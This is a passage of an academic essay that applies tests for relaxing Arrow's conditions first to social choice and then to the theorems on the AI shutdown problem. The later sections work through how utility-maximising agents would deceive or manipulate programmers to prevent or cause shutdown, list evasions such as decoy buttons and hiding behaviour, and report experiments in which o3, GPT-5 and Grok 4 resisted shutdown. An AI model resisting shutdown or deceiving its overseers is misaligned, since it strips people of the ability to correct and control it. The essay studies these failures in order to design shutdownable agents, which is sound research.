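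Smid also discusses a criterion that Igor Douven proposed for a paradox about knowledge. Douven requires any restriction used to solve the paradox to have a further reason behind it, and this reason must help explain one of the concepts involved. The same requirement makes sense for relaxing Arrow's conditions.

### The six tests

Before applying any test, we should check that the proposal removes the impossibility at all. Assuming selfish preferences doesn't, and neither does adding cardinal utilities without comparisons between people, as Sen's Theorem 8*2 shows. The remaining proposals face six tests:

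1. **Reason.** Is there a reason for the relaxation that we would accept without knowing the theorem?
2. **Purpose.** Does the weaker axiom still do the job of the original?
3. **Vice.** Does the harm that the other axioms exclude stay away, even in forms that their definitions don't cover?
4. **Extent.** Does the relaxation go no further than the reason requires?
5. **Boundary.** Can we tell whether the relaxed case obtains, and do we know what happens just outside it?
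6. **Results.** Does the relaxation lead to useful results beyond removing the impossibility?

A relaxation is ad hoc if it fails the reason test. The extent test also matters, because a good reason for a small change doesn't justify a larger one. The purpose and vice tests show whether a relaxation succeeds, which is a separate question.

History can help with the reason test. Black introduced single-peaked preferences before Arrow published his theorem, so he can't have designed them to escape it. Economists also compared people's gains and losses long before the theorem. A later proposal can also have an independent reason, but its advocates have to show that the reason would persuade someone who had never heard of the theorem.

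The extent test is easier to apply when we know the smallest change that would work. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley calculates this minimum for theorems in which several ethical principles together rank outcomes in a cycle. He proposes that an AI system making decisions about human welfare should leave some of these outcomes unranked. In Condorcet's cycle, where A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A, at least two of the three pairs must be left unranked. If only A and C were unranked, transitivity would still put A above C.

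Eckersley notes that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius had considered a much larger relaxation, in which moral theory doesn't apply to such cycles at all. Relaxing more than the minimum is sometimes justified. In Condorcet's cycle, for example, treating voters and alternatives equally is a reason to leave the third pair unranked too.

The boundary test depends on whether a group can check whether its case is safe before committing to a rule, and on whether anyone would gain from pushing the group outside the safe cases.

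The results test keeps what was right in Popper's view. New consequences, such as the median rule's immunity to misreporting, are evidence that a change captures something real, though the contraction hypothesis showed that they don't settle whether the change is ad hoc. A relaxation can also lead to unwelcome results, such as Gibbard's theorem, and these count against it.

### Scoring the responses to Arrow

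In this table, "yes" means that a response passes the test:

| Response | Reason | Purpose | Vice | Extent | Boundary | Results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked preferences | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | This suits choices along one known dimension, but few large elections fit it. |
| Value restriction | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | This describes many profiles without majority cycles, but gives no general reason to expect them. |
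| Utilities that are comparable between people | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | This works for anyone who can defend the comparisons. |
| Grades | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | This works for a panel with shared standards, but is doubtful for a national electorate. |
| Modified IIA | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | This leads to the Borda count, but parties and voters can fake the evidence it uses. |
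| Split Cycle | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | This prevents many spoilers without creating vetoes, but leaves some pairs unranked. |
| Intransitive ties or unranked pairs, with IIA kept | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | This makes the choice independent of the agenda, but brings in oligarchs. |
| Ruling out only cycles | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | This suits a large group with few options, but the agenda can matter and vetoes return as options multiply. |
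| Dropping Weak Pareto | No | No | No | No | No | No | This lets the group overrule everyone, and one person's ballot can still decide everything. |
| Infinite population | No | – | No | No | Yes | No | Real electorates are finite, and ever smaller shares of an infinite one would still hold all the power. |

The dash appears because a finite population is a fact about the group, not a condition with a purpose.

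Some of these scores depend on the application. Single-peaked preferences only partly serve the purpose of unrestricted domain. A committee that sets a tax rate every year can adopt majority voting in advance because it knows that the options will lie on one dimension, but voters choosing among twelve candidates can't do the same. The score for dropping Weak Pareto assumes that everyone understands the options, which wasn't true of the two duellists.

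The number of tests a relaxation passes is a poor guide to whether a group should use it. Allowing intransitive ties passes three tests outright and serves the purpose of the original axiom better than any other response in the table, but a group that wants to share power can't use it without giving every member a veto. Modified IIA fails the boundary test, which is a serious problem in a contested election but may not matter to friends who have no reason to misreport their preferences.

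### Choosing between scientific theories

The tests come from the responses to Arrow, so those responses can't show whether the tests work elsewhere. A debate about scientific theories is a better place to try them.

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These criteria can conflict, and Kuhn thought there were many reasonable ways to weigh them. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha 2011) compares the criteria to voters and the theories to the alternatives they rank. If each criterion supplies only a ranking and Arrow's conditions apply, there is not even one acceptable way to combine the criteria when choosing among three or more theories.

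One of several replies Okasha considers is that scientists often compare only two theories, such as those of Ptolemy and Copernicus, while Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options. Many famous disputes did involve only two theories, but climate scientists compare many models. Even a simple correlation has at least three possible explanations, since either variable could cause the other or a third could cause both.

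Another reply is to give lexicographic priority to fit with the data and use simplicity only to break ties. An empiricist could accept this without knowing Arrow's theorem, so it passes the reason test. But real data contain random errors, and a theory that fits every data point will fit the errors too. Scientists sometimes have good reason to prefer a simpler theory with a slightly worse fit, so making fit a dictator would be a mistake.

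Okasha finds Sen's approach of adding information more promising. Bayesian scientists multiply a theory's *prior probability*, meaning its probability before the new data, by its *likelihood*, the probability of the data if the theory is true. Suppose two theories have these values:

| | Prior probability | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Theory 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

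Theory 2 comes first. If its likelihood were 0.2, it would still have the higher likelihood and the lower prior, but the product of the two would fall to 0.04 and Theory 1 would come first. The rule therefore uses the sizes of the priors and likelihoods as well as their rankings. It also has an independent justification, because it follows from the laws of probability.

Jacob Stegenga objected that scientists can often say which theory is simpler but not by how much. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agrees that the Bayesian solution doesn't cover such cases, but he rejects Stegenga's further claim that the criteria must share a scale. If simplicity and fit each have a positive scale with a meaningful zero, scientists can compare a percentage gain in one with a percentage loss in the other, which is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

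Others have suggested using less precise information, such as grades. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a version of theory choice by grades, which would resemble voting by grades. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?*, however, argues that the finer distinctions this kind of escape needs are implausible.

### Morreau's restricted domain

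Michael Morreau instead argued that Arrow's domain condition doesn't suit theory choice. Changing the data can change which theory fits better, but not which is simpler. So if Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, a rule for choosing between them doesn't need to cover the case where Ptolemy's is simpler.

This is a good reason to restrict the domain. It comes from what simplicity is, and a philosopher could accept it without having heard of Arrow. It also respects the purpose of unrestricted domain, because the excluded cases can't arise. Okasha concedes the point, with some reservations about how much a theory can change and remain the same theory.

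But we still have to check whether the smaller domain avoids the impossibility. Suppose simplicity always ranks three theories ABC, while fit and scope can each rank them in any way. If fit ranks them BCA and scope ranks them CAB, majority voting among the criteria still produces Condorcet's cycle, though another rule might work.

Okasha considers two criteria, with simplicity fixed and fit free to vary, and observes that Morreau hadn't shown that an acceptable rule exists in this case. John Weymark then found one for strict rankings, but proved that any three theories include at least one pair on which a single criterion always prevails.

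For example, a rule could put the simplest theory first and rank the others by fit. The ranking is always complete and transitive, and it follows the criteria whenever they agree. The order of any two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two, because the simplicity ranking never changes. Neither criterion is a dictator, since simplicity decides every comparison with the simplest theory and fit decides the rest. The rule therefore meets all of Arrow's other conditions. But it puts the simplest theory first even if every observation contradicts it, so the vice remains in comparisons with that theory.

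In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) describes a model, Toy Science, in which Arrow's unrestricted domain is inappropriate. He acknowledges that some variants of the theorem need only a domain with enough variety, and that these still constrain theory choice to some extent.

### Theorems about a single profile

A critic could go further and hold every ranking fixed. Scientists who already have their data know how each criterion ranks the theories, so they need a rule for only one profile. IIA applies only across different profiles, so it places no limit on such a rule.

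In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems for this case. They replaced IIA with *single-profile neutrality*, which requires that if every criterion ranks x against y the same way it ranks z against w, the overall ranking must do so too.

Suppose simplicity ranks three theories x, y, z from best to worst, and fit ranks them z, x, y. Both put x above y, so by Weak Pareto the overall ranking does too. Simplicity ranks x and y above z, while fit ranks z above both. By neutrality, the overall ranking must therefore treat x against z the same way as y against z. If both pairs were ties, x and y would each be tied with z and so with each other, which contradicts Weak Pareto. So one criterion must prevail on both pairs, and by neutrality it also prevails wherever else the two disagree. The argument uses only one profile, so restricting the domain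 can't block it.

The weak point is neutrality, as these scores for the same three theories show:

| Theory | Simplicity | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 8 |
| y | 5 | 3 |
| z | 4 | 9 |

Theory z scores one point lower than y on simplicity but six points higher on fit. Compared with x, it scores six points lower on simplicity and only one point higher on fit. A scientist who understands the scores could reasonably rank the theories x, z, y. Neutrality forbids this ranking because it does not let the size of the differences affect the result.

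Paul Samuelson raised a similar objection to neutrality in social choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose one policy transfers money from Peter to Paul when Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and another makes the same transfer when Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul favours both policies and Peter opposes both, so neutrality requires the group to judge them alike. Someone who cares about poverty has a reason to reject neutrality whether or not it leads to an impossibility.

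Morreau's reason for restricting the domain doesn't help against single-profile theorems, but the objection to neutrality does. Anyone who answers an impossibility theorem by relaxing an axiom should therefore look for related theorems that don't use that axiom.

### Objections to the tests

The six tests can give conflicting results. If we used them to rank relaxations, treating each test as a voter, we might face Arrow's problem again. But the scores "yes", "partly" and "no" are grades, so we can judge each relaxation without ranking it against the others. The tests also have different roles. Whatever its other scores, a relaxation is ad hoc if it has no reason, and it has failed if it brings back the vice. The explanation of a score matters more than the score, because readers may still disagree about what counts as "partly".

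A harder objection is that whether a reason is good depends on what one already believes. Lionel Robbins would have called comparisons of utility between people an ad hoc escape, because he thought they had no scientific basis. Someone who compares people's gains and losses whenever the government changes a tax would disagree. Schindler accepts some disagreement of this kind because scientists can weigh the connections between theories differently, but he maintains that whether a connection exists is not a matter of taste.

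Some people may not accept that a reason is necessary. Smid discusses Penelope Maddy's view that the simplicity and power of set theory's axioms are enough to justify them, without support from our prior idea of a set. An advocate of a relaxation could similarly point to its good consequences. This is a fair defence if those consequences include more than avoiding the impossibility, since every successful relaxation does that.

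The tests can locate a dispute about values but can't settle it. They also let us check whether people accept the consequences of their own reasons. Someone who allows comparisons of utility between people to escape Arrow's theorem should also accept them when choosing a tax policy, even if the comparisons support a tax he dislikes. If he accepts them only to escape the theorem, they probably aren't his real reason for relaxing the axiom.

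Hindsight is another problem, because we know which relaxations succeeded and can easily find principles behind them. Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts to explain the radiation of hot objects. Schindler thinks the idea was ad hoc at the time, because physicists had no theoretical reason to believe it until they developed a theory that gave them one. A strict ban on ad hoc changes would have excluded one of the most fruitful ideas in physics.

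An ad hoc relaxation may therefore deserve more research, but that doesn't justify relying on it yet. Planck risked little by proposing an idea that might be wrong, whereas a country that adopts a bad voting rule suffers the consequences. We should judge a relaxation by the reasons available when people have to decide, and leave the results test blank if nobody has had time to find any results.

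## The shutdown theorems and the assumptions they rest on

The oldest theorems about the shutdown problem date from 2015, and most of the proposed answers are newer, so nobody has much hindsight about it. But we can still examine the theorems' assumptions as we examined Arrow's conditions.

### Five desiderata and a payoff that is hard to set

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function. Its programmers have tried to describe its normal goal but may have made mistakes, so they keep a shutdown button. The utility function should meet five desiderata:

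1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose staying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and an honest agent faces a 50% chance that the button will be pressed. Deceiving the programmers cuts that chance to 10%, but the effort reduces the value of staying on to 9. Honesty is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent deceives them. It would do so for any shutdown payoff below 7.75.

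A high payoff has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent can also alarm the programmers, at the same cost, raising the chance of a press to 90%. It will do this if the payoff for shutting down is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

Their two theorems generalize these results. An agent that can give up some utility to make a press less likely will do so if the shutdown payoff is low enough, and it will give up utility to make a press more likely if the payoff is high enough. Both theorems cover one way of building a utility function, with the payoff set too low or too high, so they don't show that every utility function fails. Soares and colleagues write only that they don't yet know of a solution that meets all five desiderata. In their small model, setting the payoff to 10, the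 most the agent could get without a press, removes both incentives.

That repair leaves little room for error when manipulating the programmers reduces the agent's utility only slightly. If deceiving or alarming them reduces it by 0.1 instead of 1, the payoff has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025.

Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception. The agent would still gain by influencing the programmers, so it would have a reason to look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

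### Preferences about the button lead to interference

Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* about a wider class of agents, which only have to behave as if they had beliefs and preferences and don't have to maximise expected utility. A *trajectory* is a full sequence of states and actions, and a *lottery* gives the probability of each trajectory according to the agent's beliefs.

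The first theorem is about a *shutdown-influencing state*, where the agent can choose among three actions. Leave lets people decide whether to press the button, Prevent makes a press less likely, and Cause makes it more likely. The actions have no other effect on what happens next. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 and a press is worth 4:

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
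| Prevent | 10% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Leave | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| Cause | 90% | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

The agent chooses Prevent. If we swap the two values, it chooses Cause. Even a tiny difference between the values determines its choice, because interfering carries no penalty in this setting.

The theorem itself doesn't use numerical values. It has six assumptions:

- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
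- **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how a lottery divides probability between them.
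- **Transitivity.** This is the same condition as for a group ranking, applied to the agent's preferences between lotteries.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

In any shutdown-influencing state, an agent that satisfies all six will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome without a press and Cause if it prefers the outcome with a press.

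The proof starts from the fact that staying on after Prevent differs from staying on after Leave only in what the agent did about the button. By the two indifference assumptions, the agent is indifferent between them, and likewise between the outcomes in which the button is pressed. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers staying on after one action, it prefers staying on after all three. By Better Chances, it then prefers a 90% chance of staying on to a 50% chance. Backward Induction connects these chances to Prevent and Leave, so the agent prefers Prevent. The final step uses a background assumption that an agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available one.

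The six assumptions don't include completeness. The theorem describes what an agent does if it has a preference about the button, so it doesn't apply to an agent with no such preference.

### Completeness and the second theorem

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have preferences about whether the shutdown button is pressed. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Under these assumptions, an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

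The proof first uses completeness. An agent that lacks a preference between X and Y may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, meaning that it would still lack a preference after a small improvement to either option. Completeness rules out gaps, so the agent must be indifferent. Transitivity then ensures that any improvement on X is also better than Y.

Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, and it discovers between zero and five facts in either case. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the trajectories have the same length. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with three, it must prefer a long trajectory with four facts to the short one with three, because it prefers four facts to three when both trajectories are long.

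Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. If the button determines which trajectory in one of those pairs the agent gets, the first theorem implies that the agent will interfere.

Ties break easily in real agents too. A designer who balances the value of shutting down against the value of staying on has to keep them exactly equal in every situation the agent meets, since one extra fact is enough to create a preference. The figure of 30 out of 36 isn't an estimate of how often a real agent would interfere, because that depends on which outcomes the agent expects and how finely it distinguishes them.

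Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term that adjusts the agent's utility so that shutting down is always worth as much as staying on. Thornley points out that such an agent violates Option Set Independence. If the only way to stay on is worth 1, the correcting term makes shutting down worth 1 too, and the agent is indifferent between them. If the agent then gets another way to stay on, worth 2, the value of shutting down also rises to 2, so the agent now prefers shutting down to the option worth 1. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise but notes that Soares and colleagues found other ways these agents fail to be shutdownable.

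### Patient agents will pay to interfere

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and other resources, which the first theorem does not account for. The third theorem suggests that having to spend them won't always deter an agent patient enough to be useful.

It uses a number, such as the number of facts the agent discovers, to represent how well the agent achieves its goal at each step. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and completeness, as before. It also assumes *Pareto Indifference*, meaning that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same numbers and the same shutdown time. The last assumption is *Patience*, meaning that in some cases the agent will accept less now to get more later, and will refuse more now if it means getting less later.

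Suppose an agent expects to discover 50 facts today and 50 tomorrow. It would rather discover 49 today and 52 tomorrow, and it would not want to switch to 51 today and 48 tomorrow. The next comparison is between the original plan and discovering 50 facts today followed by shutdown.

If the agent likes the original plan at least as much as the shutdown, it prefers 49 facts today and 52 tomorrow over 50 facts today and shutdown tomorrow, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. If it likes the shutdown at least as much as the original plan, it prefers 50 facts today and shutdown tomorrow over 51 facts today and 48 tomorrow, so it would give up a fact today to cause the shutdown.

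Completeness implies that at least one of these cases holds. If the agent had a preferential gap between the original plan and the shutdown, neither argument would apply.

Under the third theorem, the same choice arises for every trade of this kind that the agent is patient enough to make, and more patient agents will give up more. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If the agent is indifferent to adding a step just before shutdown in which it discovers nothing, it will give up all 50 facts to prevent shutdown at the second step.

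These are preferences between trajectories, and an agent can act on them only if it can prevent or cause a press by making that sacrifice. Developers could therefore try to make interference require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. They could also train agents to be impatient by giving higher rewards for early results, but impatient agents are less useful. Thornley considers this promising if people can keep the sacrifice that interference actually requires above what the agent would accept.

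### Training an agent to leave the button alone

We could also train an agent to dislike interfering, so that it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley has two objections. If developers reward the agent for not blocking a person's path to the button, it may learn only not to block the path, and still be willing to build a decoy button, hide its behaviour or talk the person out of pressing. Even if the agent dislikes every kind of interference, the dislike may be too weak to stop it when it sees an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. Patience makes both problems worse, because by the third theorem a patient agent may give up a lot to find a method that its training didn't cover.

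These objections show that developers couldn't be confident such training had worked, given how little anyone understands about what AI systems learn, but they don't show that the training would fail.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests considering preferences that depend on what someone asks. His dog drops disgusting things when told to, although it would otherwise prefer to eat them. An agent that generally preferred to stay on might likewise prefer to shut down when asked. That would satisfy the first desideratum but may not satisfy the second, because the agent could still learn to avoid being asked, just as an obedient dog can learn to eat where nobody is watching.

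### One reward for a whole class of environments

Nayebi (2025) asks in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* whether any single reward could make an agent corrigible. The agent operates in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly acts and receives a numerical reward but sees only part of its environment. It maximises the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less.

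Nayebi adds three elements to the environment. An action called OFF gives the agent zero reward from then on. REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice any genuine reward. The third element is a set of catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but which the reward function wrongly scores as positive. Nayebi's proposition is that no single scalar reward can satisfy all five desiderata across the class of environments containing these elements.

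Suppose genuine rewards are at most 1 per step, rewiring gives 3 per step, and each step counts 90% as much as the one before. In total, OFF is worth 0, genuine work is worth at most 10, and rewiring is worth 30. The agent therefore refuses OFF whenever it expects a positive total from continuing, and rewires its reward if it can. To show that the agent would also enter a catastrophic state, Nayebi constructs another environment, where it can reach a highly rewarding state only through a catastrophe. Nayebi concludes that the agent violates the second and fifth desiderata.

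The words "across the class" are a domain condition, much like Arrow's unrestricted domain. A reward must work in every environment with these elements, so the proof needs only one where it fails. The same reward might work in a factory where the agent cannot change it. A developer could restrict the guarantee to such environments, but would then have to ask, as we did about single-peaked preferences, whether the restriction excludes the cases the proof needs and whether the real situation fits the restriction.

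Two steps in the argument also depend on how we interpret the model. The model doesn't include a person with a button, so we are interpreting it when we assume that an agent that refuses OFF would stop someone else from shutting it down. REWIRE appeals only to an agent that values the rewards it would receive after tampering. Soares and colleagues instead expect an agent to judge the future by its present utility function and to resist any change to it, and such an agent might gain nothing from rewiring.

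Nayebi's own response is to replace the single reward with several ranked objectives.

### Indifference to shutdown and sensible bets

Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, derives a contradiction from two demands on an agent that should be indifferent to some event, such as its own shutdown, but otherwise maximise utility:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
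- **Weak indifference.** If one action has higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

The second condition is meant to stop the agent from paying to change the probability of the event.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A winning bet pays 1. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He also tries to talk its king into surrendering, which reduces that country's chance of winning to 10%.

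| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Under sane pure bets, the agent should bet on Southland if the courier is going to Northland. But if it bets on Southland, weak indifference requires it to send him to Southland, which saves the fee whoever wins. Once he is going to Southland, the agent should bet on Northland, and if it bets on Northland, it should send him there. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle. Audere shows how to construct a similar problem for any utility function that isn't constant.

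The proof also reveals a fault in the balanced payoff that worked in the small model of Soares and colleagues. In Audere's example, the agent's normal goal is to make paperclips. It will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is. The payoff for shutting down doesn't depend on paperclips, so the agent ignores the million it would lose.

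A commenter on Audere's post objects to sane pure bets. Suppose an AI system has the task of making people more intelligent. It can run careful studies and show people the results, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes everyone love the system. Both options make a button press very unlikely, and the virus works faster, so sane pure bets favours the virus. But people would have less control if the system released the virus, even if the chance of a press were the same.

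This is a good reason to weaken the condition, and someone who had never seen the proof could accept it. We could apply sane pure bets only to actions that influence the event in the same way. But the contradiction would remain. In the courier example, the proof uses the condition only to compare bets that the courier takes to the same country, so the weaker version still produces the cycle.

### The assumptions, their uses and their purposes

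The table below covers these results in the same way the earlier table covered Arrow's theorem. "Reward" refers to Nayebi's proposition, "bets" to Audere's proof, and the numbered theorems are Thornley's.

| Assumption | Step that needs it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | All three theorems: gives the agent one preference between two lotteries, whatever else is available | The agent's preferences are stable |
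| Backward Induction | First: connects each action to the chances it produces | The agent can plan at least one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First: makes staying on equally good after every action | None; designers would rather the agent disliked interfering |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First: extends that indifference from trajectories to lotteries | The agent handles risk consistently |
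| Better Chances | First: turns a preference for an outcome into a preference for making it likelier | The agent acts sensibly under uncertainty |
| Transitivity | All three theorems: links one comparison to the next. Bets: makes the cycle a contradiction | The agent doesn't go round in circles |
| Completeness | Second: turns a lack of preference into indifference. Third: leaves no case in which the agent won't pay | The agent can compare any two options |
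| Preferences determine choices | First: takes the agent from preferring Prevent to choosing it | Preferences predict behaviour |
| Interference costs nothing | First: leaves only the chance of a press to consider | None; a simplification |
| Many preferences between trajectories of the same length | Second: supplies the improvements that break ties | The agent does its job well |
| Patience | Third: supplies the trades between now and later | The agent can work towards later results |
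| Pareto Indifference | Third: lets a list of numbers represent a trajectory | None; a simplification |
| A single scalar reward | Reward: puts work, shutdown and tampering on one scale | Training is simple |
| A whole class of environments | Reward: supplies the chance to tamper and the catastrophes | The guarantee holds wherever the agent works |
| Sane pure bets | Bets: two of the four comparisons | The agent does its job well |
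| Weak indifference | Bets: the other two comparisons | The agent doesn't pay to influence shutdown |

The right-hand column mixes properties that people want an agent to have with properties it may have whether or not people want them. We need to sort the assumptions into these two kinds before we discuss relaxing them.

### Demands, predictions and conventions

Some of the assumptions are demands on the design. People want an agent that does its job well and works towards later results, and they would like a guarantee that holds in many environments. The five desiderata and both of Audere's conditions are also demands. We can drop a demand if we accept the loss. Thorstad, for example, doesn't require an agent to avoid causing its own shutdown, because it could be desirable for an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe to encourage people to shut it down.

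Other assumptions are predictions about what training will produce. They include Completeness, Transitivity, Option Set Independence and the other assumptions about how the agent forms preferences and acts on them. The second theorem applies if the agent has complete preferences, whether or not developers wanted it to have them.

Thorstad notes that scholars have challenged several of these assumptions as principles of rational choice. Ken Binmore rejects backward induction, Larry Temkin challenges transitivity and Amartya Sen challenges menu independence. But training could still produce agents that satisfy a principle rational agents may reject, or agents that violate a principle every rational agent should accept.

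The available evidence bears more on shutdown behaviour than on the assumptions. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered more problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time under the strongest instruction, which said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining to three models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance.

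Thorstad argues that one experiment on a harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes. It is also weak evidence about the theorems' assumptions. The models' choices changed with their instructions, which might mean they had no stable preference about shutdown, or that they had a stable preference for following the clearest instruction. To test completeness or transitivity, researchers would have to compare a model's choices across many pairs of options.

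The remaining assumptions are modelling conventions, such as dividing time into steps or representing trajectories by lists of numbers. We can change a convention without changing the agent, but we should check that the conclusion still holds. The third theorem provides this check for the assumption that the agent loses nothing by interfering. Nayebi's choice of zero reward for OFF affects which desideratum the agent violates. If all other rewards were negative, the agent would shut itself down at once, violating the third desideratum instead of the second.

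Some assumptions belong to more than one of these groups. Patience is a demand because developers want patient agents, but the claim that a particular agent is patient is a prediction. Similarly, a developer can decide to train with a single reward, but the claim that the trained agent will maximise that reward is a prediction.

### Why a prediction is harder to relax than a demand

Arrow's conditions mostly constrain rules that people write. A club that no longer requires a complete ranking can adopt Split Cycle, and its next vote may leave some candidates unranked. But a developer's decision to drop completeness doesn't change the agent, and the developer still has to find a way to train one with incomplete preferences.

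The closest parallel in social choice is a restricted domain. Assuming that voters' preferences are single-peaked doesn't make them so. David Miller hoped that public discussion would, which is similar to proposing a training method, but experiments only modestly supported this.

A relaxation of a prediction therefore has to pass a seventh test, *achievability*. We must be able to produce an agent with the weaker property, confirm that it has the property, and keep it that way. For each assumption, Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. In his first survey, he found no assumption for which both answers were a clear yes. He doubts that an agent could be useful without Backward Induction or Better Chances. He thinks we might be able to train useful agents that violate Transitivity, but doesn't see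 how this would help keep them shutdownable. Completeness was the subject of his work in progress, which led to the proposal known as POST.

The second question matters because violating an assumption doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone. An agent with circular preferences about ice cream violates Transitivity but might still disable the button. Thornley argues that we can't be sure an agent won't interfere unless we are sure that it violates at least one of the assumptions.

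Confirming a violation is also harder than it is for Arrow's conditions. A theorist can read a voting rule and prove that it violates IIA, but developers have to infer a trained agent's preferences from its behaviour, and an agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently.

An engineer has an easier task than a social choice theorist in one respect. A theorist who drops one of Arrow's conditions has to persuade the group that it can do without that condition. An engineer doesn't have to show that incomplete preferences are rational, because people need an agent to be useful and safe, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. Wanting an agent to shut down is a good reason to try to give it unusual preferences, but it is no evidence that training will succeed.

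## Judging incomplete preferences as a way out of the shutdown theorems

Thornley's second and third theorems both assume completeness, and the first applies only to agents that have a preference about the button. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferential gaps only about how long they run before shutdown. They would still care how well they do their work.

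### Why indifference breaks and a gap does not

If the agent that discovers facts is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, adding a fact to either makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. If the agent has a preferential gap instead, it still has no preference after the fact is added. People seem to have such gaps too, for instance between two careers when a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't settle the choice.

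Making the agent indifferent between every short trajectory and every long one doesn't help. It would then be indifferent between finding three facts on a short trajectory and three on a long one, and also between finding three on a short one and four on a long one. By transitivity, it would be indifferent between finding three and four facts on a long trajectory, so it would have no reason to look for the fourth.

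An agent that wants more facts but has no preference about how long it runs must therefore have gaps in its preferences. The proof of the second theorem then fails at the step where indifference is inferred from a lack of preference.

### How an agent with these gaps chooses

Thornley calls his condition Preferences Only between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

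He defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. When each action leads to a known trajectory, a POST agent picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

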